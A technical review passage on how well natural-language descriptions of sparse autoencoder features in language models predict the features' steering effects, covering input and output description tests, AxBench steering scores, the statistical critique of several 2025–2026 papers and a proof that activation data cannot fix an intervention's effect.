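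Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each description two pass-or-fail tests, one on inputs and one on outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. For the output test, the model under study continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature steered at four strengths, which gives 12 texts. It does the same for two other features chosen at random. The description passes if the judge picks the set of texts that came from the described feature.

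Input-side pass rates aren't comparable between neurons and SAE features. A neuron almost always has some activation, so a useless description would pass about half the time. An SAE feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences produces a tie, which counts as a failure. The output test has a known chance level of one third, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy. It produces one verdict per feature, so it is better suited to comparing ways of writing descriptions than to judging whether any single description is right.

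### A description that fits the input and not the output

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a feature from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. They projected the feature's direction straight onto the model's vocabulary and took the 20 tokens it most favoured. The top five were all forms of the word "primary", and 82% of the tokens that most strongly activated the feature were among the 20. A description such as "the word 'primary'" would therefore predict the feature's activations well.

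From the same description, one would expect steering to make the model write "primary". Arad and colleagues also measured this, using a score based on how much strong steering raises the probability of the favoured tokens. The feature scored 0.000005, while a successful output feature scored 0.81. When they steered strongly on the opening "She saw a", the model wrote "school" repeatedly, so the feature seems to promote what usually follows "primary".

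Whether this counts as a failure depends on the causal test, and the same description of the same feature could plausibly pass two tests and fail a third. A judge who counts continuations about the concept "primary" would find few, so the FADE faithfulness score would probably be low. In the three-way choice, the judge might well pick the text that repeats "school" over texts from two random features, since "primary school" is a common phrase. A patching test could check whether the feature makes the model continue as though the previous word were "primary", and the steered text suggests that it does.

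### Does a failed causal test show that the description is false?

Bills and colleagues point out that their method explains a neuron only as a function of the input text, so its descriptions don't cover the neuron's effects. In their example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help to keep count of sentences. "Full stops" correctly describes the input in both cases. If steering this neuron doesn't produce more full stops, that shows that its effect differs from what activates it, not that the description is wrong.

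This is a good objection to using steering tests as a general measure of whether a description is true. Activation patterns don't determine what an intervention will do, so we can't expect a description written only from activations to cover the intervention's effects. Puri and colleagues partly avoid the problem by assuming that a feature should make content about its concept more likely, which they call a simplification that won't always hold.

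The objection has less force against Huang and colleagues' patching test. It checks whether the model's answer changes in line with the input that the neuron supposedly represents. It therefore tests whether the model uses the information that the neuron reads, even if the output never mentions the described concept. The result may still depend on the task. A number neuron might matter for comparing dates but not for converting miles to kilometres, so Huang and colleagues tried two tasks for each concept. They accept that a failed task can't refute a description outright, but argue that each failure should lower confidence in it.

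Vague descriptions make it harder to tell what a failed test refutes. Huang and colleagues cite the description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Somebody has to decide what such a description covers before running either kind of test, and the decision may differ between the two. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might include olives in the input test, while the judge in the steering test might accept only text about pizza.

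When an explanation fails a causal test, the researcher can narrow down why by also testing its predictions on similar text and writing a separate description of the feature's effects. If the original explanation predicts badly, it is wrong about the input. If it predicts well and the description of effects passes the causal test, the feature activates on one thing and promotes another. If it predicts well but no description passes the causal test, the feature may have little effect by itself, or an effect too complicated to put into words. Most published averages combine these cases.

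A researcher who uses the input description to choose a feature for steering also can't rely on the objection. The researcher is assuming that the description covers the output, even if the person who wrote it didn't.

### Descriptions written from outputs, or from both sides

If the mismatch of questions explained the whole gap, descriptions written from a feature's effects should pass the causal tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of writing them. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the model's final weights to score every token, and an explainer then describes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Token change actually intervenes on the model. The researchers run 32 random passages with the feature held at a high value, record which tokens gain or lose most, and give the explainer that list. Neither method requires searching for text that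 activates the feature.

Descriptions from activating text usually scored higher on the input test than those from vocabulary projection or token change, and lower on the output test, often by large margins. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85.6% of descriptions from activating text passed the input test, compared with 71.2% for vocabulary projection and 74% for token change. The features and tests stayed the same and only the source of the descriptions changed, so this reversal is good evidence that some causal failures occur because the description covers what activates a feature while the test measures the feature's effect on output.

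Puri and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale:

| Source of the description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages, their own prompt | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Activating passages, from Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words in activating passages | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary projection | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

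The three input-based methods differ in clarity by up to 0.15 but have identical causal scores. Switching to vocabulary projection raises the causal score by 0.08. Puri and colleagues say this often lowers the predictive scores, but the drops are small compared with the Neuronpedia descriptions: 0.05 in clarity, 0.02 in responsiveness and none in purity.

The gain of 0.08 calls for some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, the first two methods have the same predictive averages as here but a faithfulness of 0.17 instead of 0.21, so something in the procedure evidently shifted the causal score by half the size of the gain. Both methods shifted equally, so the comparison within the table probably still holds, but comparing 0.29 with a figure from another experiment would exaggerate the benefit.

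Vocabulary projection can also be wrong about a feature's effects, because it skips all the layers between the feature and the output. For the "primary" feature, it gives forms of "primary", whereas steering gives "school". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from vocabulary projection do worse on the output test in early layers and improve with depth, as one would expect if later layers transform what the feature adds. In early layers, a description based on an intervention is therefore safer.

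Combining both kinds of information worked best overall. On Gemma 2, combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. The main exception was on Llama neurons, where a more elaborate input method passed the input test 89.8% of the time, slightly more than any combination. That method generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score.

Some of this advantage may come from the tests. One way to combine descriptions is to join them end to end, and neither test penalises a joined description if one half is wrong. If the description mentions both finance and war, the judge can match it to steered text about war and ignore finance. A fairer comparison would be to join each output description to an input description of an unrelated feature and measure how much of the gain remains.

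Even the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for SAEs trained on the model's main running state, and 45% to 50% of the time for SAEs trained on the output of single sub-layers. If the judge guesses whenever it can't recognise the effect, these rates mean that it recognised the effect for only about half the features in the first group and 18% to 25% in the second. The failures could reflect features without a describable effect, badly chosen steering strengths, or a weak judge, but they can't all come from testing input-only descriptions on outputs.

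Output descriptions can also help researchers find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used prompts based on the tokens a feature promotes or suppresses to try to activate 1,850 SAE features that had never activated on the text Neuronpedia used. They succeeded for 62% of the features on the residual stream and 9.1% of those on sub-layers. This is weaker evidence for the descriptions than the success rates suggest, because 73% of the successes came from a prompt with just a start-of-text marker and one token, and only 12% came from sentences that a language model wrote from the descriptions.

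Gur-Arieh and colleagues read and compared the input and output descriptions of 100 SAE features in Gemma 2, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. The share of similar pairs is probably lower among features in general, because the researchers left out descriptions that failed either test.

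In one of their examples, a feature activates mainly on text about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the input and output descriptions suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Neither test checks that claim, because the input test doesn't measure what the feature promotes and the output test uses prompts unrelated to business. Checking it would require steering the feature on both business and unrelated prompts and comparing how often the model writes such phrases.

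## Interpretability scores and steering results

Interpretability scores are much faster to compute than steering scores. When Wang and colleagues evaluated their 90 SAEs, interpretability took 8 to 12 minutes per SAE and steering took 15 to 23 hours. Researchers could save much of that time if interpretability scores predicted steering scores. Across whole SAEs they do so weakly, and mainly for SAEs with few active features. For choosing single features, a quick test of a feature's effect on the output seems to be a better guide than evidence about what activates it. Wang and colleagues also claim that the relation between interpretability and steering scores vanishes among the features that steer best, but their calculation doesn't test that.

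### Input scores and output scores

The "primary" feature described above comes from a larger study by Arad and colleagues, who asked whether features promote the same tokens that activate them. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens ranked highest by vocabulary projection.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral opening "In my experience," and find the favoured token that ranks highest as the next word. The score is the change in

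(1 − r / V) · p

where p is that token's probability, r is its rank and V is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is almost 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. If amplification moves a favoured token from almost nothing to second place with a probability of 0.3, the output score is about 0.3.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern is reversed. Both scores are low in the layers between. Few individual features score high on both.

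This is good evidence that most features don't promote the tokens that activate them, but weaker evidence about how interpretable they are. One feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. An explainer might still find a simple description of the text that activates it, and the feature would then score well on detection. Both scores also depend on vocabulary projection, so a middle-layer feature could steer well and still get a low output score if its 20 favoured tokens don't reflect its real effect.

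The few features that score high on both measures often steer slightly off target. One of them activates on "contact", but amplifying it fills the text with "lenses". Because "lenses" is also among the tokens it promotes most, the feature gets a fairly good output score (0.22), although the text isn't about contact.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to filter features. They steered with each feature and counted its favoured tokens in continuations of up to 20 tokens. Continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 favoured tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The filter also helped when they considered only later layers, so it does more than select the right layers. But the filter and the outcome both measure how far steering promotes the same 20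 favoured tokens, so some agreement between them is almost guaranteed. A fairer test would measure success without using those tokens.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

AxBench, the benchmark behind Wang and colleagues' steering score, provides such a measure. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of finding and controlling concepts in a language model. Their detection test asks whether a method can tell text that contains a concept from text that doesn't. It resembles purity, because the model's internal activations serve as the classifier. Their steering test produces the score from 0 to 2 described earlier. These are the steering scores on Gemma 2 9B, as Arad and colleagues reproduce them:

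| Method | How it steers | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Trains a small set of extra weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both detection and steering | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
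| SAE | Amplifies the feature whose description matches the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | Amplifies the feature that best detects the concept in labelled text | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Methods based on internal representations, such as DiffMean, did best at detection, but DiffMean was far behind at steering. The two tests gave consistent results for SAEs, which weren't competitive on either, and for ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues designed and which was competitive on both.

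The last two rows are more relevant to choosing a feature. SAE-A uses labelled examples to find the feature that best detects a concept, but that feature steers no better than the one whose description matches the concept. So better detection didn't improve steering here. This result is less convincing because the two methods may often choose the same feature, since AxBench takes its concepts from feature descriptions.

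Arad and colleagues applied their output-score filter to the same benchmark:

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold. That is right relative to the SAE score that Wu and colleagues published, but Arad and colleagues got much higher scores than that before filtering. The strictest filter multiplies their own unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Wang and colleagues also tried the output score on their own SAEs, and it multiplied the steering score by 1.7 to 1.8. A gain of somewhat less than twofold is a more realistic estimate.

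Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because judge models are unstable. A difference in formula may also have contributed. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averages over responses, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over responses and then take the harmonic mean. If one response gets 2 for the concept, 0 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, the AxBench score is 0 because each response has a zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score and can give a much higher one, so these SAE scores aren't comparable with the AxBench scores for LoRA or ReFT-r1.

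Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the filtered SAE average covers only concepts that have a responsive feature, while the other methods had to steer towards every concept. Arad and colleagues' claim that filtered SAEs rival supervised methods is therefore too generous. They also report that the SAE score at layer 20 is 90.7% of the best comparable method's, but that is the ratio to LoRA's score. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and the SAE score is 87% of its score. The evidence that the filter finds better features within an SAE is much stronger.

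Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to improve steering by labeling features better. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of a feature and a tag, they predicted that a post had the tag if the feature activated on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They measured these predictions with an F1 score, adjusted as if every tag occurred in one post in 1,000. If a tag occurs in 1% of posts, this makes each false alarm count about ten times as much. A feature that activates on far more than the tag's topic therefore scores badly, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUC does not detect overly broad descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded features with an output score below 0.001 and kept the 50 best pairs.

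Jørgensen and Hansen report that features chosen using both activations and an output score steered almost as well as the LoRA reference on AxBench, though not as well as prompting. When they chose features by activations alone, the features still had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels. This is the best evidence so far that accurate information about activations can identify features that steer.

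The two methods had different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the SAE-A result. SAE-A must find a feature for every concept on a list, while Jørgensen and Hansen keep only the strongest matches between any feature and any tag. They also choose a separate steering strength for each feature, and they report that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. An exceptionally good match between a feature and a concept may predict how well steering works, even if ordinary differences in detection don't.

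### Ninety SAEs compared

Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs on one middle layer of each of three open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each model has one SAE for every combination of five architectures and six sparsity levels, which range from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. Each SAE has about 16,000 features.

For each SAE, they drew 100 features at random from 1,000 scored ones and averaged their interpretability scores. They then steered with each feature on ten instructions, using five to choose among six steering strengths and the other five to calculate the steering score. GPT-4o-mini rated whether the generated text contained the concept in the feature's description.

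Across all 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau between interpretability and steering scores is 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair also has the better steering score about 65% of the time ((1 + 0.298) / 2), compared with 50% by chance.

The relation varies a good deal between groups of SAEs:

| Group | SAEs | Tau | Pairs in the same order |
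|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 active features | 15 | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 15 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 15 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | 15 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | 15 | −0.05 | 48% |
| BatchTopK | 18 | 0.32 | 66% |
| Gated (decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly) | 18 | −0.20 | 40% |
| JumpReLU (sets activations below a learned threshold to zero) | 18 | 0.42 | 71% |
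| ReLU (the standard design) | 18 | 0.36 | 68% |
| TopK | 18 | 0.39 | 69% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 0.22 | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 30 | 0.46 | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 0.31 | 65% |

About two thirds of the 4,005 pairs in the overall figure compare SAEs from different language models, a choice people rarely face, but including them has little effect on the result. Within-model tau averages 0.33 over the three models, and tau for the cross-model pairs must be about 0.28 to produce the overall figure.

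### How certain are the group results?

Wang and colleagues print a 95% interval beside each group, but these aren't confidence intervals in the usual sense. For the SAEs with about 50 active features, the estimate is 0.54 and the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.37, so it excludes its own estimate. The intervals for the other groups are also centred on zero. They match the range that tau would cover if the two scores were unrelated, when its standard deviation is

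√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For n = 15 this is 0.19, and 1.96 times that is 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.34 for 18 SAEs and 0.25 for 30, again almost exactly the printed limits. The caption calls the intervals "permutation-based", which fits because shuffling the scores many times and recording tau each time would produce such a range.

On this reading, an estimate outside its interval is unlikely to be due to chance. Six of the 14 groups have such an estimate, most clearly Qwen (p = 0.0008) and the sparsest SAEs (p = 0.003). The estimates of −0.22 and −0.20 are both inside their intervals, so the study gives no good evidence that interpretability harms steering in any group.

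The decline with the number of active features is more convincing than any single value. A straight line through the six values falls by about 0.13 per level, with a standard error of about 0.05 if the groups are independent. The groups aren't fully independent, because each contains the same models and architectures. Still, the result is useful because researchers often work with SAEs with few active features, for which 77% may be more accurate than 65%.

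Part of the overall relation may come from how the interpretability score treats sparsity. The judge sees 14 passages of 21 tokens each, four chosen because the feature activates there and ten drawn at random. In an SAE with 50 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature activates on 0.3% of tokens and, if tokens are independent, in about 6% of random passages. With 820 active features, it activates on 5% of tokens and in 66% of random passages. Real activations cluster, which lowers both passage figures. Under the independence assumption, a judge that recognised the four chosen passages and rejected the other ten would have an expected accuracy of 0.96 for the first SAE and 0.53 for the second, even if it understood the strong activations equally well in both.

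Denser SAEs may therefore get lower interpretability scores partly because of how the scores are calculated. If they also steer worse for some other reason, the two scores will agree across sparsity levels even though neither explains the other. Comparing SAEs of similar sparsity avoids most of this problem. The average tau over the six sparsity groups is only 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The cleanest comparison would fix both sparsity and the language model, but that leaves only five SAEs per group, and Wang and colleagues don't report it.

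Jørgensen and Hansen found features that steer well in both sparse and dense SAEs, and they present this as evidence against the importance of sparsity. Their result is compatible with the finding that average interpretability doesn't predict average steering among dense SAEs, because a dense SAE can still contain some well-labelled features that steer.

### Noise and different concepts

The steering scores average 0.133, 0.171 and 0.142 for the three models on a scale that goes up to 2, so most responses probably got a zero on at least one rating and therefore scored 0 overall. If 10% of responses scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.15 and the standard deviation of a single response's score would be 0.45. With 100 features and five responses each, the standard error of an SAE's average would then be about 0.02 if all 500 responses were independent, and 0.045 if the five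 responses for each feature always got the same score.

This noise could be as large as the real differences between SAEs, and it makes the measured agreement lower than the true agreement. A tau of 0.298 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. If both averages had a reliability of 0.7, the true correlation would be about 0.64, or a tau of 0.45. Wang and colleagues could have estimated the reliabilities by drawing a second set of 100 features from each SAE.

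Each SAE also has its own 100 concepts, taken from the descriptions of its features, and some are much easier targets than others. One description is "the word 'from'" with some related contexts, which a judge could find in almost any text. Another is "terms related to sports, programming, or specific keywords from various contexts", which is too vague to steer towards. An SAE might get a higher steering score because its descriptions are easy to satisfy. The interpretability score uses the same descriptions, so a flaw in them could make the two scores agree more or less than they otherwise would.

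A comparison of whole SAEs also does not show whether the scores agree among the features of one SAE. Wang and colleagues had both scores for about 9,000 features and could have computed tau within each SAE. The result would need careful interpretation, because a feature's interpretability score is based on 14 verdicts and its steering score on five responses, so both are far noisier than the SAE averages.

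### Selecting features by token confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the relation was weak because many features hardly steer at all. To find those that do, they amplify a feature tenfold on the opening "From my experience," and record how much the model's confidence changes. In their experiments confidence is

C = −log p

where p is the probability of the most likely next token, so a lower C means a more confident model. If amplification raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls from 1.61 to 0.22 and the change is −1.39. They select the features with the largest changes in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure ignores which token becomes more likely. It doesn't depend on vocabulary projection, but it can also select a feature that disrupts the output without promoting its concept.

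| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The improvements calculated from the table's averages are only 41%, 37% and 13%, so the 52.52% is presumably an average of the percentage improvements for individual SAEs or architectures, which can be very large when the starting score is low.

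Some of the gain probably comes from choosing the best subset after seeing the results. For each SAE, several subsets were tried, some with as few as one feature, and the one that steered best was kept. With the invented distribution above (10% of responses at 1.5 and the rest at 0), picking two features at random and keeping the better one would raise the expected score from 0.15 to about 0.25. The output score had to use subsets of the same size, which disadvantages it if that size was best for the rival method. A fair comparison would choose the subset on some instructions and score it on others.

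After this selection, Wang and colleagues found a tau of −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07. Their abstract says that the correlation between interpretability and utility vanishes. But the tau compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, which is a different quantity from how well the selected features steer. Here are two invented SAEs:

| | SAE A | SAE B |
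|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Steering before selection | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Steering after selection | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gain | 200% | 100% |

SAE B is more interpretable than SAE A and steers better both before and after selection, so ranking the two by interpretability or by steering gives the same order. SAE A gains more from selection because it started lower, so ranking them by gain reverses that order. In the real data, the more interpretable SAEs also tended to have higher starting scores, which lowers the correlation between interpretability and gain. A tau near zero for that correlation is therefore compatible with a positive correlation between interpretability and steering after selection. Wang and colleagues could compute the latter correlation directly from the scores they have.

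The interpretability score and the gain are also based on different features. The score is still the average over all 100, while the gain depends on the few that were selected. If those few are unusually easy or hard to describe, the SAE's average won't show it.

Even a tau computed on the right quantities might fall after selection for a purely statistical reason. Selecting features for their causal effect removes the weak ones, so the SAEs may differ less in how well they steer, and a correlation usually shrinks when the range of one variable does. For example, if selection halves the standard deviation of the steering scores, a correlation of 0.45 drops to about 0.24, even though the underlying relation is the same. It is unclear whether selection narrowed the range in these SAEs, but a weaker correlation among strong features wouldn't by itself show that interpretability had stopped mattering.

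### Predicting steering from activation statistics and geometry

The output score and the confidence measure both require an intervention on every candidate feature. Two papers from 2026 examine predictors that don't.

Many steering methods run the model on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, rank features by how differently they activate on the two sets, and steer with the top k together. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that this ranking misses useful features. They tested four such rankings on three tasks: making text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge. Steering success mostly rose quickly as they added features, then levelled off or fell.

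They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random ones from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these mixed sets beat the regular top 100. This is weak evidence against the ranking, because the best of 32 attempts would probably beat the original even if the ranking were fairly good. In another experiment, filling up a core set with random candidates did worse than the regular top k for all four rankings, so activation statistics do contain information about steering.

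The paper's own method fills part of the set with features whose directions are close to those of top-ranked features, because an SAE may split one concept over several similar features, only some of which stand out statistically. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, but usually by less than three percentage points. On the larger Gemma 3 12B, the changes ranged from −0.2 to 2.8 points.

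The consistent direction of these gains is more persuasive than their size, because most of them are smaller than an unexplained difference between experiments. For Gemma 2 2B on toxicity, the unmodified rankings score 71.3% to 73.8% in the main results but 66.5% to 70.4% in a later comparison.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, predict from the SAE's weights alone. For each feature, they measure how crowded its surroundings are, as the average cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest other directions. They then find the smallest steering coefficient that raises the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Features in crowded areas generally needed smaller coefficients. The rank correlations between crowding and the coefficient, leaving out features that never reached the threshold, were:

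| Model and layer | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, wider SAE | 89 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 |

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering along one direction also pushes the model along similar ones, which adds to the effect if the neighbouring features also promote refusal. In support, they found that the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. But the same pattern would appear if the easily steered features were themselves more closely aligned with the refusal direction, since neighbours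 point in similar directions. Comparing features that are equally aligned with refusal but differ in how crowded their neighbourhoods are would separate the two explanations.

The weights can help order candidates but not set the coefficient. Regression models that used crowding and two related measures explained at most 7% of the variance in the coefficient on held-out features. On Qwen3, the rule would even have misled a researcher, because the 15 features that never reached the threshold were mostly in crowded areas, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

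The study also covers only features that Khan and colleagues had already selected, first for activating on safety-related prompts and then for measurably affecting the output. It therefore shows how large a steering coefficient a promising feature needs, but not whether geometry could replace the causal test in finding one. A feature that needs only a small coefficient may still steer badly. Khan and colleagues excluded incoherent responses but didn't measure side effects, which may be more common when a feature works by activating its neighbours.

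## Why activation patterns do not fix the effect of an intervention

In the steering experiments above, activation statistics predicted a feature's effect only loosely. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this can happen even with perfect data, because natural prompts generally don't determine what an edit to a model's activations will do. They also split the error of a common prediction method into three parts. Their proof applies to scores for written descriptions too, though they didn't test these. The proof doesn't establish how often activation patterns and effects agree in practice. Experiments so far suggest that they agree more often than chance, but not reliably enough to replace a causal test.

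### Two models with identical data

Suppose a layer has only two activations, x₁ and x₂, and that they are equal on every natural prompt. Model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂:

| Prompt | x₁ | x₂ | Output of A | Output of B | A with x₁ set to 0 | B with x₁ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Models A and B have the same activations and outputs, so any correlation, significance test or probe gives the same result for both. But removing x₁ eliminates A's output and doesn't change B's.

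Many other models fit the same data. For any number c, a model that outputs (1 − c)x₁ + c·x₂ gives the outputs in the table, and raising x₁ alone by 1 changes its output by 1 − c. If c is 3, the output falls by 2. The natural prompts therefore don't determine even the sign of the effect.

### Intervention attribution and Proposition 1

Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) the output of interest (such as the log-probability of the right answer) and Δ(H) the edit. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes with each activation. Guo and colleagues define the intervention attribution of an edit as its first-order effect:

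attribution = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

Attribution estimates the effect of an edit by multiplying each activation's change by its gradient and adding up the results. For example, adding 1 to x₁ is the edit (1, 0). Its attribution is 1 in model A, where the gradient is (1, 0), and 0 in model B, where the gradient is (0, 1). Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, while the edit in ablation depends on how active the feature is. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient at a layer, which can then be used to calculate the attribution of every feature there. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a circuit-search method, uses the same approximation.

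Let V be the set of directions in which natural activations vary, meaning all linear combinations of the differences between activations on natural prompts. In the example, V contains only multiples of (1, 1). By Proposition 1, if the average edit ū lies outside V, then for any attribution value, some function matches F on every natural prompt and gives the edit that value.

The proof constructs such a function. Take the activations x₀ from one natural prompt and a vector w at right angles to V, and define

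G(x) = F(x) + w · (x − x₀)

On a natural prompt, x − x₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero and G equals F. But the gradient of G differs from that of F by w, which changes the attribution by w · ū. Since ū lies partly outside V, we can choose w to make this change any number. The effect of the full edit changes by the same amount, so the first-order approximation doesn't cause the problem.

The effect of an edit inside V can also be ambiguous. The functions x and x³ have the same values at −1 and 1, but their slopes there are 1 and 3, so a small edit at either point changes their outputs by different amounts. Keeping the edit within the directions that natural prompts vary along removes one source of ambiguity, but it doesn't guarantee that the data determine the edit's effect.

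### How much the proposition covers

The proposition no longer applies if natural activations vary even slightly in every direction, because V then contains every possible edit. Guo and colleagues measured V within groups of at most 11 prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside V. Such a result is almost inevitable with groups this small, because 11 prompts vary in at most ten directions, and a random direction in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small has about 99% of its length outside any given ten. The measurement shows that the proposition applies to these small groups, but it is weak evidence about what a much larger collection of text would leave undetermined.

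More varied prompts don't necessarily help a score computed from one feature at a time. Suppose x₂ equals x₁ plus random noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of x₁'s. V now contains every direction, and comparing both activations with the output would show which one each model uses. But a researcher who looked only at x₁ would still miss the difference, because its correlation with the output is 1 in model A and 0.995 in model B.

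The proposition also allows functions with arbitrarily steep slopes. If every slope in the two-activation example were between −1 and 1, c would have to lie between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ by 1 could then have any effect from 0 to 1, so the effect could not be negative. Natural data can therefore support conclusions about interventions when combined with a justified limit on the model's behaviour. *Position* (2026) recommends that interpretability papers disclose assumptions of this kind.

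### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Researchers can use a linear probe to predict an edit's effect from the observed relation between activations and output. In the simplest case, they compute a score s for each prompt, such as how far the activations point along a feature's direction, and fit a straight line from s to the output. If the line has slope β and the edit changes s by k on average, the predicted average change in the output is kβ.

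To compare this with the attribution, let g be the average gradient and t the typical change in all the activations that accompanies a one-unit rise in s across prompts. Theorem 1 of Guo and colleagues then gives an exact result:

predicted change − attribution = S + O − E

S = k(β − t · g)

O = (kt − ū) · g

E = average of (Δ(H) − ū) · (∇F(H) − g)

The Stein residual, S, measures how far the slope of the fitted line is from the model's average local slope. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations. It is also zero if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction, no matter how curved the output function is.

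O, the omitted-variable term, arises because a rise in s on natural prompts usually comes with other changes that the edit doesn't reproduce. The term is zero if the natural changes and the edit have the same first-order effect on the output. The simplest case is an edit along the direction that s measures, when s is uncorrelated with activations along every orthogonal direction.

E, the edit–gradient covariance, is nonzero when the edit is larger or smaller on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. It is zero in ordinary steering, where every prompt gets the same edit, and whenever the gradient is the same on every prompt.

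Guo and colleagues give one small example of each term. The actual effect in the last column comes from applying the full edit:

| Source of error | Natural activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | x₁ = x₂ | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

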